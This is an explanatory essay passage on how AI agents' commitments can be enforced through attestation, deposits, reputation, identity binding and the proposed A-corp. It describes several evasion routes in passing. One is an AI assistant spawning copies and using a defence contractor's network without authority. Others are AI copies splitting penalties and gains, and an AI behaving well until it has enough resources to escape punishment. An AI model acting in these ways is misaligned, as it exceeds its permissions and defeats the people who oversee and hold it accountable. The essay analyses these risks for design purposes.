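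The family still needs attestation to verify that the Airlock is running the right program, but it no longer needs to attest the agent or understand how the agent makes decisions. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties verify the program rather than its host. But people with physical access to servers have forged attestation quotes, so the family would be wise to choose a host other than the travel agency.

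### A wrapper for all the players

The proof for the commitment wrapper in Ondras's Lean-Verified Handshake covers Stag Hunts with two or more players, including ones whose payoffs differ between players. The case for cooperating is easy to see if the wrapper makes every agent defect unless all of them attest "cooperate".

In one Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Without the wrapper, a player should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will. With the wrapper, attesting "cooperate" yields 4 if the other player does the same and 2 otherwise. Attesting "defect" always yields 2, so the player risks nothing by attesting "cooperate".

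Ondras formally states the assumption that the information source is trustworthy, and gives one example of a source that meets it and one that doesn't. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which presents the same result, describes the assumption as an external attestation that faithfully reflects intent. It also reports that automatic checks on all 56 parts of the formal development found no hidden mathematical assumptions. These checks can't establish that the attestation is truthful.

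An override does less damage in this Stag Hunt than in the cluster. A player who bypasses the wrapper while the other cooperates gets 3 instead of 4, so it has no reason to bypass it. The wrapper is mainly needed to assure each player that the other will cooperate. In the cluster, bypassing the same wrapper raises the principal's payoff from 3 to 5, so the wrapper would need to control the booking account, as the Airlock controls the family's money.

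### Side contracts

Even when a gate enforces its terms perfectly, the parties can make other deals that change what those terms achieve. For example, if the cluster limits the booking company to half, the company could pay another customer to book the rest and run the company's jobs. With the payoffs above, it would gain by paying less than 2. It could also pose as that other customer. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that checking identities is an impractical defence, because software agents can create false identities more easily than people can.

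A better agreement would have the cluster reserve half its capacity for the counterpart. The counterpart could then use its half no matter who booked the other half, even if the principal used a false identity or made a deal with another customer.

Side deals can also corrupt whoever operates the enforcement system. On a blockchain, the operator who decides the order of transactions can see other people's pending transactions and profit by inserting its own before or after them. Sun and colleagues expect similar behaviour from intermediaries between AI agents. An intermediary that vouches for the agents' programs could take a bribe to misreport them, and perhaps no single agent could prove it.

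Using several reporters doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the studio's escrow follows the majority of five reporters on whether the machines ran. Each reporter earns $10 if it agrees with the majority and nothing otherwise. The booking company never provides the machines, but it publishes a blockchain contract that pays $11 to any reporter that falsely says the machines ran and ends up in the minority.

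If the other four reporters are honest, a reporter can now earn $11 by lying and $10 by telling the truth. If the others lie, it earns $10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. If they are evenly split, it earns $10 either way. Reporters who care only about these payments will therefore all lie. The company collects $640, and its side contract pays nothing because no liar is in the minority. Blockchain researchers call this the P + epsilon attack. The escrow has followed its rules, and the company needed only a credible promise to pay the bribes.

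A company can also use a side contract to get a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Before joining the merged machine, the principal could publish a contract that stops it from joining unless the counterpart pays it 1.9. The principal would then get 4.9. The counterpart would keep 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it gets without an agreement, so it has a reason to accept. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents proposed such contracts and got almost all the gains. They also expect agents to compete to commit first, perhaps by blocking messages that carry others' commitments. If both companies publish such contracts before seeing the other's, their demands conflict, neither joins, and each gets 1.

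## Deposits, reputation and legal liability

However well a gate works, the booking company will often keep some way of acting outside its attested agent. The counterpart can still rely on the agent if the company would lose more than it gains by overriding it. In the cluster, overriding raises the company's payoff from 3 to 5, so the expected penalty has to be at least 2. That penalty could be a forfeited deposit, a damaged reputation, or legal liability.

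### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the company deposits *L* with an independent escrow service, which returns the money after Friday unless somebody shows that the company broke the agreement. Let *d* be the probability that someone detects an override and attributes it to the company. The company then earns 5 − *dL* on average if it overrides and 3 if it keeps the agreement, so it has no reason to override if *dL* is at least 2. If *d* is 1/4, *L* must be at least 8, which is more than the company earns from two honest agreements.

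Unlike a fee for quotes, a deposit goes back to a company that keeps its word. At 5% annual interest, tying up a deposit of 8 for a week costs the company less than 0.01.

An honest company has more to fear from a wrong verdict. If it loses its deposit *L* by mistake with probability *e*, it expects 3 − *eL* from keeping the agreement, and *L* has to be at least 2/(*d* − *e*) to deter cheating. With *d* at 1/4 and *e* at 1/20, the minimum deposit rises from 8 to 10. The honest company then loses 0.5 on average, but it will still sign because the agreement is worth 2 to it. If *e* is more than half of *d*, any deposit large enough to deter cheating costs an honest company more than 2 on average, so it won't sign.

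The escrow service could pay a forfeited deposit to the counterpart. With *L* at 8 and *d* at 1/4, the counterpart would have an expected payoff of 2 even if the principal cheated it, more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The counterpart would also have an incentive to accuse an honest company of cheating. Giving the money to charity removes that incentive but leaves the victim uncompensated.

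The service also has to limit how many agreements one deposit supports. If the company pledges the same deposit of 8 to each of ten counterparts and breaks all ten agreements at once, it gains 20 and risks only 8.

Some principals would gain more from overriding than others, and the counterpart may not know which kind it is dealing with. Deterring one that would gain 10 takes a deposit of 40 at the same *d*. But a principal that the deposit deters behaves like a bound one, so with the cluster's payoffs the counterpart can still cooperate if at least a third of principals are bound or deterred.

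### Detection without attribution

The counterpart will usually notice on Friday that the cluster is full. But the bookings may have come from an account in the name of a firm it doesn't know, and the escrow service shouldn't take the booking company's deposit for a stranger's bookings.

Suppose the counterpart has a 90% chance of noticing the extra bookings, a 40% chance of then tracing them to the company, and a 70% chance of proving that the company had promised not to make them. Multiplying these gives a *d* of about 1/4, so the minimum deposit is about 8. Perfect monitoring of the cluster would reduce the deposit only to about 7, while doubling the chance of tracing the bookings would reduce it to about 4. If the company hid its connection so well that the counterpart could trace the bookings to it only 10% of the time, the deposit would have to be about 32.

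AI agents make this kind of concealment easy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues point out that people risk liability for what their agents do, so even well-intentioned users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace.

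A victim also has to come forward. Friedman and Resnick (2001) report in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback for trading partners who deserved it. Users apparently feared getting negative feedback in return.

### Starting again under a new name

Public feedback could replace part of the deposit. The company's agent signs with a key, and other customers could publish how each key's owner has behaved. If a bad record would cost the company 4 in future business, a deposit of 4 would be enough at a *d* of 1/4. But the company could abandon the key, start a new enclave and present a new key with an equally valid quote.

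Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem for online communities. In their model, players meet at random each round and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name. After every round some players leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

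If names are permanent, players can defect against anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so nobody gains from cheating. If new names are free, a player can cheat an established player, gain 1 and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but in a large community somebody will sooner or later defect by mistake or for fun, and cooperation will end for everybody.

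The solution that still works after such mistakes is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and mistakes are very rare. Established players then have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to make a cheat who returns as a newcomer lose as much as the cheating gained.

These dues fall on honest newcomers too. Each loses about 1.05 in the first round and recovers half of it by later exploiting other newcomers, for a net loss of about 0.53 out of a possible lifetime total of 10. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where mistakes happen, so honest newcomers have to bear some distrust as long as new names are easy to get.

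Dues of this kind already exist. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and risk getting nothing back.

In the cluster, other companies could refuse to cooperate with a new key for its first few agreements. The key's owner loses 2 with each refusal, because it gets 1 instead of 3. With *d* at 1/4, a cheat that has to replace its key must lose 8, so other companies would have to refuse a new key four times. An honest newcomer would also lose 8, but it would get back a deposit of the same size. Friedman and Resnick mention such deposits only briefly. The one disadvantage they see is that a central authority has to decide who has misbehaved.

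A waiting period alone would be even weaker. The company could create ten keys on the same day, let them all age, and have nine replacements old enough to be trusted when it cheated with the first. To prevent this, the owner has to give up something of value for each key separately.

An entry fee for each new name can deter players from cheating and returning under another name, without a central judge, but a single fee rarely works for both rich and poor players. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a given sum matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee would have to exceed 100 to stop rich players from cheating and paying again. A poor player expects to earn at most 10 over a lifetime, so any fee above 10 keeps poor players out.

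Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies only one name per person for a given community. People may still use ordinary names, but others distrust anyone who does. The intermediary signs the new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows that a person has a name but not which one. Ford and Strauss, at MIT, also blame disposable identities, rather than anonymity itself, for the lack of accountability online. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online persona.

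A company could send ten employees to such a party and obtain ten identities. For companies, the certifier would have to check who owns and controls each applicant, which is harder than counting the people in a room.

Even a permanent name is worth protecting only if its owner expects to need it. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model don't know in advance when they will leave, but a company that plans to close next week can cheat without worrying about its record, unless it hopes to sell its name with the business.

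### Identifying the instance, the agent or the principal

A bad record deters the company only if the record names something that the company can't easily replace.

| What the record names | What it can establish | How the company can escape the record |
|---|---|---|
| Instance, by its key or agent ID | Which running program made a statement | Start another instance |
| Program, by its measurement | Which rules the instance followed | Change a line of code |
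| Agent, by a registration that outlasts its instances | Which instances belong together | Register another agent |
| Principal, by its legal identity | Who answers for all its agents | Use a subsidiary or somebody else's name |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for several of these levels. An agent ID would identify one instance and could link it to any sub-agents it creates. *Identity binding* would connect an agent or its actions to a legal person, as a registration plate connects a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep that person's name private and reveal it only to someone with a right to know.

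If the cluster used only agent IDs, the booking company's attested agent would have a clean record, since it did what it promised. The second agent would have a different ID and could disappear after Friday. Identity binding would show that both belonged to the same company, but only if the cluster required it for every account, because otherwise the company would leave the second agent unbound.

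Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts. They think platforms may start to require identity binding to prevent such schemes. The drawbacks of identity binding include leaks of personal information and less protection for whistleblowers.

Whoever checks the identities must also do it properly. TrustARC sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A careless registrar of agents could likewise attract the companies that most needed to hide.

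*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. It excludes cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, and an override is usually such a case.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need for AI agents. *Thin* identity connects an agent's actions to a human principal, so that a court can hold that person responsible. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the AI itself a reason to behave. They think thin identity won't be enough, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

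They describe identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why thick identity has to follow goals. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter either of them. Copies of an AI that share a goal could be like the twins in the second case, with one copy sacrificing its deposit while another collects the gain.

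Arbel and colleagues propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A managing AI would hold the A-corp's private key and give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and keys, so a bank could check a signature in milliseconds. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to require AI agents to act through A-corps and require businesses to check their credentials.

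The A-corp would provide thin identity through its registered owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything. An AI that manages an A-corp's assets would be careful about sharing control with AIs that have other goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. An A-corp could be fined without anyone counting the AIs inside it, and its managers would be left to work out how to avoid the next fine.

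Some legal scholars doubt that AI systems need a legal identity. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans, and Maarten Herbosch's argument that today's agents depend too much on people to need legal personhood. They consider Herbosch's argument already out of date. Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime and would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could deny unregistered AIs access to their markets and to computing power.

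Arbel and colleagues also consider the danger that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do harm. An A-corp would give it a legal way to gather them. They reply that the AI would acquire these resources where authorities could see and confiscate them, and that a lawful route to its goals would make rebellion less attractive. They say they will also address criminals who switch identities, but they don't return to the subject in their replies to objections.

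That omission is important for the booking company. The law attributes to an A-corp every action that carries its digital certificate, and no others. The company could promise restraint through one A-corp and book the rest of the cluster through an ordinary account or a second A-corp. The registry might reveal that the two A-corps had the same owner, but the first would still have kept its promise.

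Arbel and colleagues would also normally limit the owners' liability to what they had invested. If the A-corp had assets of 3 and *d* were 1/4, its owner would risk an expected loss of 0.75 to gain 2. Courts can make owners pay more if the owners underfunded the entity, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners who directly order a wrong are liable themselves. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively and are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is necessary. In the meantime, a counterpart could ask the parent company to sign the agreement too.

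### What a quote adds to a lawsuit

Attestation can make it much easier to prove what the company promised. The company signs its agent's public key with a key that a registry lists as the company's. The agent then signs the promise and requests a quote that covers its public key and a hash of the promise. The counterpart keeps these records and a copy of the program's source code.

In a dispute, the company can't easily claim that the terms were different or that an impostor's agent made the promise. The source code also shows how the program defined "peak hours". In the earlier example, the counterpart had a 70% chance of proving the promise. If these records made proof almost certain, *d* would rise from 0.25 to 0.36, and the minimum deposit would fall from about 8 to 5.6.

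The wording of the promise has to cover the override. If the company promises only that "this agent will book no more than half the cluster", the second agent's bookings don't break the promise, and a perfect attestation quote would help the company's defence. The company should promise that neither it nor anyone acting for it will book more than half. The counterpart then needs the cluster's records to show who made the other bookings and who paid for them.

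A promise by the company can also cover a shutdown, which no program can prevent. If the film studio's machines never arrive because the company shut down its agent, the studio can still claim the deposit or sue.

### Principals that a penalty can't reach

A company can't pay more than it has, whatever a court awards. Suppose the counterpart wins damages of 100 against a company with assets of 5. With *d* at 1/4, the company expected to lose only 1.25 when it decided to override, so the prospect of a lawsuit did not deter it. The company may also have paid its assets out to its owners beforehand. A deposit avoids this problem because someone else already holds the money, but it excludes honest companies that can't raise 8. An insurer could put up the deposit, but the company would then have little reason not to override unless the insurer could recover the money from it.

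If the principal is in another country, the counterpart may win its case and collect nothing. An even chance of enforcing the judgment would halve *d* and double the penalty needed. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's A-corps, as they already do with ordinary companies, but they expect such agreements to be slow and difficult. Until such agreements exist, the counterpart is safer with a deposit held where it can collect the money than with a promise to pay damages.

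Deposits become impractical when the principal has a lot to gain. If secretly breaking a one-month pause in AI training were worth $1 billion to a developer, and *d* were 1/4, the deposit would have to be $4 billion. At 5% interest, posting it would cost an honest developer about $17 million for the month. A large developer might be able to afford that, but many of its competitors couldn't.

Some gains could also put the principal beyond punishment. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from the training run might not care about $4 billion, and no court could make it pay more. An AI with enough resources to achieve its goals would no longer need its deposit or its reputation.
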